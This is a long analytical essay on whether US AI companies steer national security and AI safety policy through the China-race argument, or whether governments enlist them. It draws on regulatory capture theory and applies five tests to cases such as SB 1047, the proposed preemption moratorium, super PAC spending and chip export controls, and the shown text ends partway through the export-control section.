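# Do AI companies steer national security policy, or do governments enlist AI companies?

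## The two readings and how events can tell them apart

Since 2024 the leading AI companies of the United States and China have drawn closer to their governments. Companies sell models to armed forces, governments decide which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, and both cite national security to justify what they do. Observers disagree about who steers whom. The capture reading is that companies steer security policy to serve their commercial interests rather than the public's. The enlistment reading is that governments use contracts, licences, ownership or threats to make companies serve geopolitical strategy.

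The disagreement matters most for restraint, meaning any limit that slows, sets conditions on or stops the development or release of an AI system because it may be unsafe. If companies steer policy, limits will be about as strict as the companies want. If governments steer it, a company that wants to slow down may be unable to.

A single event will usually support either reading. Suppose a defence ministry pays a developer to run its models on military networks. The contract would have the same price and signatories under both readings. In the first, the company has gained a rich customer and a good argument against future regulation, since few legislators want to restrict a defence supplier. In the second, the state has gained a tool and leverage over the company, which could lose revenue if it displeases the ministry.

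### What counts as capture

The capture reading draws on fifty years of theory. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. The state has a power to coerce that no company has, and an industry with enough political strength will try to use that power. According to Stigler, such an industry asks for cash, barriers against new competitors, action against rival products (butter producers want the government to suppress margarine), and fixed prices. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though the idea came to be known by that name.

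One of Stigler's examples was a security policy. The United States limited oil imports, officially to ensure enough domestic supply in a war. Stigler put the cost to Americans at $5 billion or more a year, and he thought oilmen would laugh at the official reason. He compared the import limits with the alternatives. A tariff would have given the Treasury the profits from keeping foreign oil out, so a government that cared only about war should have preferred one. The refiners could have asked for cash, and a sum worth as much to them as the limits would have cost the public about half as much. But new refiners would have entered the industry to claim a share of the cash. It is still useful to ask whether the stated threat behind a security policy explains the choice of instrument or only the need for some instrument.

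The theory of regulatory capture can cover export controls and defence contracts, although neither is regulation in the everyday sense. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the work that followed Stigler. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* credits Dal Bó with a broad view in which economic regulation includes every form of state intervention in the economy. In this sense, capture happens when the companies that a policy affects come to direct it.

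Companies can steer policy in several ways. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, distinguishes influence through money, information, and social ties and status. Money includes campaign contributions and the prospect of a well-paid job after leaving office. A regulator who wants to serve the public may also back down when a company threatens political or legal retaliation, and Dal Bó's review treats this kind of coercion separately.

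Information is harder to judge. Officials who write rules for a complicated industry need facts that only the industry has. AI developers understand their systems better than regulators do, Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. The political scientist Nolan McCarty modelled this problem mathematically, as Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. He found that a rule that relies on company expertise will often suit the company, even when the regulator is honestly trying to serve the public. He also found that such a rule may still be better than either a ban or no rule at all.

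The last route is a shared outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. ProMarket's summary of his argument gives three mechanisms: regulators side with people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know. Kwak argues that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks won over federal agencies partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 works, treats such social processes as a more common threat than bribery in established democracies.

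In AI policy, the obvious candidate for a shared outlook is the China-race argument, which holds that a rule or limit on US AI companies would let China take the lead, so the government should reject it. An official who sincerely believes this will oppose regulation without being paid to. But he may have come to believe it without any company's help. Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions have too many causes for anyone to easily isolate the influence of a shared outlook.

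### How much proof a charge of capture needs

Because the charge is so easy to make, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for it. They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore show three things:

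1. an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that critics could show it to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift.

Scholars have often skipped the last step. For example, in 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, predicting that the new commission would come to share the railroads' view. Writers have long cited his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that an observer with a stake in the outcome made a prediction.

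The evidence is even weaker for another standard example, the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band. Later writers inferred that existing stations had arranged the refusal because they stood to gain from keeping competitors off the air. Moss and Carpenter cite archival work that found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and manufacturers had also supported the refusal. Wallach notes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, his review of the book, that broadcasters were divided and that some of them pushed hardest for a wider band. Carpenter explains more generally in his chapter, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, that a policy may match an industry's wishes because the industry and the public want the same thing on that question.

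One possible test is that an AI security policy serves the public if the reduction in danger from attack, accident or misuse outweighs the policy's drawbacks, and if its stated security purpose would still justify it without any company profiting. People can dispute whether a particular policy meets this test, and they should be able to. An export rule that slows a hostile military would pass, but a rule that only protects one firm's prices would fail, even if its supporters cited the military threat.

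Wallach finds the standard so strict that hardly any case meets it. The editors' own best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry to the US airline business, and even there they call part of the proof elusive. In the same book, Susan Webb Yackee, who studies how agencies write rules, uses a looser method and infers capture from an industry's heavy and consistent influence on federal transport rules. Wallach objects that her data can't distinguish a business that corrupts a policy from one that wins an argument fairly. Both objections seem right, and they are reasons to expect stronger or weaker evidence of capture rather than proof. Carpenter and Moss also allow for degrees of capture. In what they call weak capture, industry influence makes a policy worse, but the public is still better off with the policy than without it.

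Firms can also use capture to weaken regulation or stop it from taking effect, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. One tool is preemption, federal action that overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter. Their example comes from the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. But when voters choose a government that promised to deregulate, industry may have had little to do with the deregulation that follows.

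Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from Stigler's theory. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites it to argue against new AI statutes, because large technology companies would shape the rules and use them to entrench themselves. That danger is real, but the argument leaves out the other half of the theory, which is that companies might also prevent rules. That half matters here because the China-race argument is a case for fewer rules.

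### Enlistment and its instruments

Stigler also briefly mentioned the opposite possibility, that an industry may be "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes." He thought burdensome regulation was exceptional, but under the enlistment reading, the exception has become common in AI.

Procurement is the mildest way for a government to influence a company. The government writes conditions into the contract, and a company that dislikes them can turn down the sale. Export licences give the government more leverage, because a chipmaker needs official permission to sell abroad, and officials can ask for something in return. A government can also gain influence through ownership, by buying a minority stake, demanding a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, or taking control outright, as the US government did with General Motors in 2009.

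The US government can also use some instruments without a company's agreement. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law, lets the president direct private production for national defence and demand information from companies. The Pentagon has threatened to use it against Anthropic. A supply-chain-risk designation is a finding under US procurement law that bars a supplier's products from defence systems and from contractors' work on them. A designated supplier can lose far more than its military sales, because a contractor may find it simpler to drop the supplier altogether than to keep its products out of defence work only.

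Several of these instruments would also fit on Stigler's list of favours. Officials can withdraw a licence, but it also keeps newcomers out of the market. A contract gives the government leverage over the company it pays. The instrument a government used therefore doesn't show who wanted it.

In 2024, researchers in AI governance forecast that the American government would increase its control over the AI laboratories without seizing them, which they called "soft nationalization". They expected control to grow because private American companies lead in AI, advanced AI will affect the balance of military power, and American governments treat technological superiority as a priority. But they doubted the prediction that the government would eventually seize the laboratories and merge them into one secret programme, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. Some of the laboratories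 belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, whose shareholders would fight a seizure in court and in Congress. American policymakers also tend to believe that private competition produced the country's lead and that a takeover would squander it, and the government could get most of what it wanted with less trouble without one.

On this view, Washington gradually adds levers of control as events give it reasons to. The researchers sorted these levers into thirteen groups and ordered each group from light to heavy. For computing power, the government might first ask companies to report what they have, then cap how much a single project may use, then require permits, and finally own the large computing clusters itself. For management, it might start with advisers, then take board seats, then choose the executives. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, set in 2029, Washington responds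 to news that China has built swarms of autonomous drones by demanding security clearances for AI researchers, seats on company boards and permits for the newest chips, but it does not buy any laboratories.

If the forecast is right, the lack of a dramatic takeover is weak evidence against the enlistment reading. Its proponents also expected the government to limit specific dangerous uses, but not to slow frontier development in general without an international agreement that included China.

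Early readers of the forecast objected to the label, saying that a government contract or an inspection falls far short of nationalization and that most industries are heavily regulated. Their objection matters because if every contract counts as a means of control, no event could be evidence against the enlistment reading. That reading should require the same evidence as its rival, namely that a company departed from what it would otherwise have done and that government action caused the change. A company's claim that the government drafted it is not enough, since the company may have wanted the work all along.

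### Mutual dependence, and a state that is not one thing

Perhaps neither side directs the other, and each needs what the other has and gains from the alliance. Spending figures give this mutual-dependence reading some support. According to Segal, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A government that wants advanced AI quickly has to get it from companies. Segal calls the laboratories "indispensable partners for states" and powers in their own right, and he thinks the United States has yet to find a stable balance between the two.

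The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, describes what companies get in return. It argues that for years industry used talk of a race with China mainly to fend off regulation. More recently, the same talk has supported industrial policy, in which the state promotes chosen industries through investment, subsidies and trade rules. Companies gain patronage and protection from regulation, and may also come to seem too strategically important for any government to let them fail. In exchange, the state expects them to work less on targeted advertising and more on technology for national security, though AI Now finds the terms hazy.

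The bargain predates the second Trump administration. AI Now traces much of it to President Biden's executive order on AI, his national security memorandum and his export controls, which came with conditions such as security measures and the use of renewable energy. Trump repealed the order. According to AI Now, he also rolled back the conditions while increasing government support.

That sequence looks like a bargain shifting in the companies' favor. It doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because AI Now mostly shows that government policy and company lobbying ran in parallel. The strongest evidence it reports is that OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if Washington did not support it enough. That threat was an attempt to steer policy, but it doesn't establish that the attempt worked.

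Mutual dependence also has a weakness, since almost any mixed set of events fits it. To be useful, it should rule out cases where one partner repeatedly suffers heavy losses from the other's actions and cannot retaliate. In such cases, the dependence is mostly one-way.

The state may be several actors, not the single one assumed in all three readings so far. AI Now describes a Trump administration divided between officials who are hawkish toward China and favour tariffs, and officials who want American AI to expand across world markets. Companies are divided too. Nvidia and Oracle lose customers when chip exports are limited, and both have complained bitterly, while a developer that sells no chips has no such customers to lose. Each faction of officials may therefore have its own corporate allies. If so, a policy reversal may mean only that one alliance of officials and firms has beaten another,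 and it would be more useful to ask which office acted and for which firm.

### The five tests

Five tests can help sort these possibilities, and each of the eight cases from 2024 to 2026 ends by applying them. An invented example shows how they work. A developer called Larkfield signs a five-year contract to run its models on a defence ministry's networks. The ministry then announces that only developers with a security licence may bid for such work.

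| Test | A result that points to capture | A result that points to enlistment |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the policy? | Larkfield's lobbyists circulated the licence rule a year before any official mentioned it. | Ministry planners wrote the rule, and Larkfield first read it in the official notice. |
| Who gained and who paid? | Rivals drop out, Larkfield raises its prices and taxpayers cover the bill. | Larkfield turns away better-paying customers to make room for the ministry. |
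| Who prevailed in a conflict? | The ministry asks to inspect the model, Larkfield refuses and the ministry renews anyway. | The ministry wants a use that Larkfield forbids, and Larkfield rewrites its policy. |
| What did refusal cost? | Larkfield declines a second order and loses only that order. | Larkfield declines a second order and the government blocks its exports. |
| Did the policy outlive a change in company interests? | Larkfield comes to dislike the licence rule, and the ministry drops it. | Larkfield comes to dislike the licence rule, and the ministry keeps it. |

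If the two sides depend on each other, both would have helped write the draft, conflicts would end in compromise, and refusal would hurt the ministry about as much as it hurt Larkfield. If the faction account is correct, the answers will differ between offices and between companies.

The test of who gained is the weakest by itself, since every policy helps somebody. It is stronger when combined with Stigler's question of whether the security purpose explains the form of the benefit. The proposal test depends on dated documents, and even these can mislead, because a shrewd company proposes what it knows officials already want.

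Conflict is more informative because it shows what happens when the two sides want different things. But a thoroughly captured ministry would never quarrel with Larkfield, so the public record underrepresents the cases where capture worked best. The refusal test has a similar gap, since companies that expect punishment may comply before anyone threatens them.

Inertia can also keep a policy in place after it has stopped being useful to a company. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a federal standard for cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi took their silence as a sign that the rule now protected them from newcomers. The silence could equally have reflected public support, or the many points at which the American system can block change. The persistence test is therefore most informative when somebody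 powerful has tried to change the policy.

None of the five tests measures sincerity. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive honestly believes that her country will lose the next war without her models. If she drafts the rule, gets it adopted and can have it withdrawn when it no longer suits her, she has still captured the policy. Carpenter and Moss would disagree, because they define capture as requiring that a firm knowingly and actively push policy away from the public interest. The tests still require the firm to act, but not to know that it is working against the public interest. Outsiders can rarely establish what an executive privately believes, and a definition that excluded sincere executives would miss much of the influence that Kwak describes. Finding that a company captured a policy therefore does not mean accusing anyone of lying.

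## Lobbying against AI safety rules with the argument about China

Years before ChatGPT existed, American technology companies were already arguing that regulation would make the United States fall behind China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had harvested Facebook users' data. In 2016 he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

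In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. People in American defence circles noticed it as quickly as people in the industry did, so the companies did not invent the fear of Chinese AI. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that same year that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch, which shows that a company can make the argument to the right people and still fail to convince them.

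The argument about China has since become routine. The AI Now Institute finds that industry and national-security figures use it against antitrust enforcement and data-privacy law. Safety rules are a better test of its effect, because companies' interest in avoiding costs can clearly conflict with the public's interest in avoiding accidents.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer calls it the first American proposal of its kind. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

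The industry campaign got the veto it wanted, but Newsom gave a different reason for it. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. This may not have been his real reason, since a governor of California has many motives to keep technology companies happy. Those motives would also support the capture reading, but the cause of the veto would then be the companies' economic weight rather than the argument about China.

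The industry was also divided over the bill. OpenAI opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. China was still as much of a rival in 2025 as in 2024, so the China-race argument alone can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

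### The Action Plan and the push for preemption

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Transformer's reading, invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI used competition with China to argue for building data centres faster, increasing government purchases of AI, and loosening copyright limits on training data. It also asked for relief from state AI laws. Google's submission said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition".

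The finished plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up infrastructure projects, discouraging state AI regulation and accelerating government purchases, especially by the Defense Department. The plan overlaps heavily with OpenAI's list but does not address copyright.

The order of events makes the overlap weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office, about two months before OpenAI filed its submission. By March 2025, a competent lobbyist could have guessed which proposals the White House would welcome. OpenAI may have shaped some details of the plan, but it can't have caused the earlier turn toward deregulation. Other companies and investors had been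 talking to the Trump campaign before then, and their influence is harder to date.

Federal preemption of state AI laws is a better test, because the companies wanted something specific and opponents fought it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Its proponents warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. State officials of both parties had objected to losing their powers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the moratorium.

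Trump then took up preemption by himself, signing an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, overstates the order by calling it a ban on state-level regulation.

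A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. State AI laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them, and Congress had refused to override them in the vote described above. The order may still discourage new ones even if the federal government never wins in court, since a small state may decide that an AI law isn't worth a federal lawsuit.

Stigler's question about the choice of instrument applies to the moratorium. If the purpose was to stay ahead of China, Congress could have overridden only the state rules that slow the training or release of advanced models. The House text covered most state rules aimed at AI models or automated decisions, including rules on how an insurer or landlord uses software to screen applicants. Requiring a landlord in Denver to explain a rejection seems unlikely to help the Chinese military. The security argument can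 justify some preemption, but the moratorium went far beyond that, and companies that sell or use AI would have benefited from the additional preemption.

### Money and appointments

Lobbying budgets are a poor measure of influence. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* reports that AI developers steadily raised their quarterly spending but still spent far less than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft. It suggests that political committees and donations to the president's projects may influence policy more than ordinary lobbying does, because the White House has largely dictated AI policy.

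The largest of these efforts is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched it in August 2025, and it raised over $100 million. It backs candidates who share what it calls "the pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Meta launched two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and one to support sympathetic candidates for state office. Meta also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. The group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

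Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored his state's AI safety bill. This choice is unusually clear evidence of intent, which Carpenter and Moss require and critics of industry often just assume. A committee of this kind can also influence legislators outside the race it enters, because they can see what happened to Bores and why. Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe a precedent in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). One expert they interviewed said that when Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who opposed "misguided" regulation, many elected officials took it as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

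The companies also made smaller payments, to Trump's inauguration fund. It raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Altman and Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, each gave $1 million as individuals. Each of these donations was about 0.4 percent of the total, so it seems more like a payment for access than a way to buy a policy.

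Appointments probably matter more than lobbying. David Sacks, who became the White House's lead adviser on AI, had invested in Meta, Amazon, xAI and Palantir. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells data services to AI developers and the Pentagon. Vice President Vance had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, who spent $15 million supporting his 2022 Senate campaign. These officials knew how the industry sees regulation without being lobbied. But Trump chose them, possibly because he already agreed with them.

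### Whether fewer rules would help

The charge of capture depends partly on whether removing safety rules would make the country safer. Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems but challenges the China-race argument on security grounds. He calls giving up safety oversight for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if the lead a country gains lasts, regulation slows developers substantially, and being ahead adds more security than having fewer safeguards takes away.

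As evidence against the first assumption, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that fast, a country that gives up safeguards to gain one will soon lose it and still face the danger.

Someone who expects AGI soon can answer Abiri's objection that leads are short-lived. If the first country to build AGI gains a permanent advantage, a two-month lead at the right moment is enough, and a narrow gap makes every month more valuable. According to Transformer, this view was popular among policymakers in the Biden years. But several of the officials who later pushed for deregulation don't share it. Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and Sacks defines winning as getting the world to run on American technology. Abiri's objection is a good one for a contest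 over market share that will go on for decades.

His case against the second assumption is weaker. He argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability and attracting investment. But he acknowledges in a footnote that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. Emission standards may have helped electric cars, but that is little evidence of how a testing requirement affects a company that releases a new model every few months.

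The third assumption is about the purpose of the rules. Abiri expects deregulation to leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term, then to make biological weapons easier to develop, and eventually to lead to AGI that nobody can control. Racing doesn't protect against these dangers, because an American model without safeguards can help an attacker anywhere. His title refers to this outcome, in which each country drops its rules for fear that the others will, and all of them end up less safe. The argument seems right for rules on misuse and loss of control, such as those in SB 1047. It applies less to state rules on, for example, disclosure in advertising, where the security stakes are low whether the rules are kept or dropped.

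China may also not be running the race that American companies describe. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that the race framework obscures the differences between the two countries' goals. Yet the leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and the narrow performance gap that Abiri cites shows that Chinese developers are close behind, whatever their government intends. The rivalry is real, but there is much less evidence that a safety test would decide it.

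### What researchers have measured

Researchers have tried to study industry influence on AI policy directly, and their results are more modest than their titles suggest.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

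| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, for example by withholding it | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The China-race argument belongs in the first row, agenda-setting. Wei and colleagues write that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can win an "AI arms race". They cite one interview and one news report for this claim, so the row's count of 15 reflects concern about agenda-setting in general. The counts also depend on a small sample, found partly through personal referrals, and on a list the interviewer supplied.

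Most of the experts did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. Most of them feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation to shut out competitors, the danger that Stigler made famous. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047 and Trump's return to office, so the same people might answer differently now.

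Birhane and colleagues defined 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Forty-nine of the articles also contained a justification for the industry's position. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and then appeals to the national interest, which include talk of an AI race.

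Birhane and colleagues state that they do not seek to quantify how much capture occurs or what causes it, so the number 249 is not a measure of capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles that came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing stories about corporate influence, but in 3 percent of the 75 that the team sampled from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. So the choice of articles strongly affects the result.

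The labels were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35, they had no mechanism in common. They settled their disagreements by discussion, so the final labels don't show that another team would choose the same ones. Some of the mechanisms, such as ignoring copyright law, also aren't capture in the usual sense, because the company breaks a rule rather than rewriting it.

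*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell, traces how the technology industry has used the China-race argument since 2017 in hearings, advertisements and policy papers. Companies have used it to ask for military contracts, lighter regulation and, depending on the company, tighter or looser limits on chip exports. Much of Transformer's article, which one of the four wrote, is based on this paper. A history like this can establish who made the argument and when. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if companies had not made it, because it covers the times companies raised China but not the times officials raised it first.

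The article calls for some care because Hashim edits Transformer, and the publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the research groups that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip policy. Transformer discloses the funding. In an earlier paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this with approval and adds that China might feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. But the capture reading requires the story to have come from the AI industry, and "US-associated actors" include generals, senators and think tanks as well as companies.

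### Did the companies cause the policy?

This evidence shows that companies often made the argument to people with power, and that policy sometimes changed in the direction they wanted. Two further studies examine whether the argument led to those changes, but neither establishes that it did.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. She finds that they used shared stories about technological progress to support some forms of regulation and to make others seem unworkable or even anti-American. Companies could plausibly spread their outlook to legislators this way. But senators chose the witnesses, and a senator who already believed in a race with China would have invited the people most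 likely to agree.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to test whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that other groups cannot match. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

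The result is a reason to lower estimates of what OpenAI achieved merely by naming China 30 times in a document. It doesn't rule out that the companies influence policy, because a firm that can call the White House doesn't need heavily footnoted comments to do so. Other studies that Tran and colleagues review, including Yackee's, find that well-resourced businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

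Defenders of the companies can also say that many people who make the China-race argument believe it, which is surely true of some, as Transformer concedes. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He then started an investment fund based on the same thesis, and the fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He may be sincere, but that doesn't show whether the advocacy changed policy.

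A more serious reply is that officials had their own reasons for invoking China. The researchers He and Heeks reviewed the academic and policy literature on an "AI cold war" and found that state actors and policy commentators largely drive that framing, because they see AI as central to national security and ideological competition. They also report that critics think the framing serves technology firms and defence contractors. The Biden administration fits their account well. Its senior officials talked about China constantly and cited it as the reason to limit chip sales, against Nvidia's wishes.

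But the Biden administration also issued the executive order on AI that Trump revoked. Both administrations believed the US was in an AI race with China, and only Trump's concluded that states should stop regulating AI. Belief in a Chinese threat therefore can't alone explain preemption. The likely additional explanations are a general Republican dislike of regulation and the influence of the companies and investors closest to Trump. The available evidence doesn't distinguish between these two, and they probably reinforced each other.

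Companies lost some of these fights, most clearly in the 99–1 vote, and took different sides in others. In California, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills about outside assessment of AI systems, which is evidence that the industry does not oppose all rules. But companies may support a bill for several reasons. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less enthusiastic about it in private.

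### The five tests

The dates of the proposals support the view that AI companies steered policy on preempting state laws, but count against it for deregulation in general. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws two months before the House voted for the moratorium. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order before OpenAI asked for anything.

The companies would have gained most from the moratorium, while residents of states with AI laws would have lost the protection of those laws. The moratorium's breadth is the best evidence that it had purposes besides security.

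AI companies have a mixed record in open fights over regulation. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, as the companies opposing it wanted, but the state later enacted SB 53. The Senate rejected federal preemption of state AI laws, and the president then pursued it by executive order. The companies did better when one sympathetic official could decide than when a hundred senators had to vote in public. This fits the faction account better than the view that the industry controls the government.

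The refusal test is of little use here because no government demanded that companies make the China-race argument. Anthropic broke with much of the industry over the moratorium, but its later troubles with the administration had other causes as well. Nothing in these episodes looks like enlistment, because companies were already paying for the campaign and officials didn't need to press them into it.

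It is too early to tell whether the White House would keep using the argument about China once AI companies stopped benefiting from it. In 2023 Altman came to Washington in favour of broad AI regulation, by 2025 OpenAI was trying to avoid it, and in 2026 leading developers began calling for binding national rules. A company can want national rules and still want Washington to override the states, so the December order doesn't yet conflict with what they say they want. If they come to prefer strict federal limits and the White House keeps refusing in the name of beating China, the argument will no longer serve the people who spent the most on spreading it.

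## Chip exports to China

AI companies have cited competition with China as a reason to loosen safety rules. On chip exports, they have used it to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argues that the United States wins by selling its technology to the world, including China. Anthropic argues that keeping the best chips away from China is how the United States wins. The government has sided with each company at different times.

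The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the export licences that American chipmakers need, each for a particular product and foreign buyer. It also sets a review policy for each kind of product and destination. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start by assuming they will refuse an application, while under "case-by-case review" it has a real chance of approval. The bureau can switch between these policies without asking Congress, and the export-control law lets it skip the public comment period that most new rules require.

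Chips are easier to control than other parts of AI, such as research papers, which anyone can copy in seconds. A frontier developer needs thousands of physical chips, and few companies can make good ones. Before the US controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95 percent of China's advanced chip market, and China provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

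China makes far fewer AI processors than American companies use. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports a July 2025 letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China. He wrote that Huawei's manufacturing partner would make only 200,000 Ascend 910B processors that year, while American companies planned to deploy over 14 million AI processors. Moolenaar overstated the difference by comparing one Chinese product with all American deployments, but the gap is still large.

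### The 2022 controls

Nvidia did not want the first controls, but the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it, was among the bodies that did. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and many of its members came from industry. In 2021 it called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

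On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, relying on reporting by WIRED, traces the key work to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and at the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had also worked at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers.

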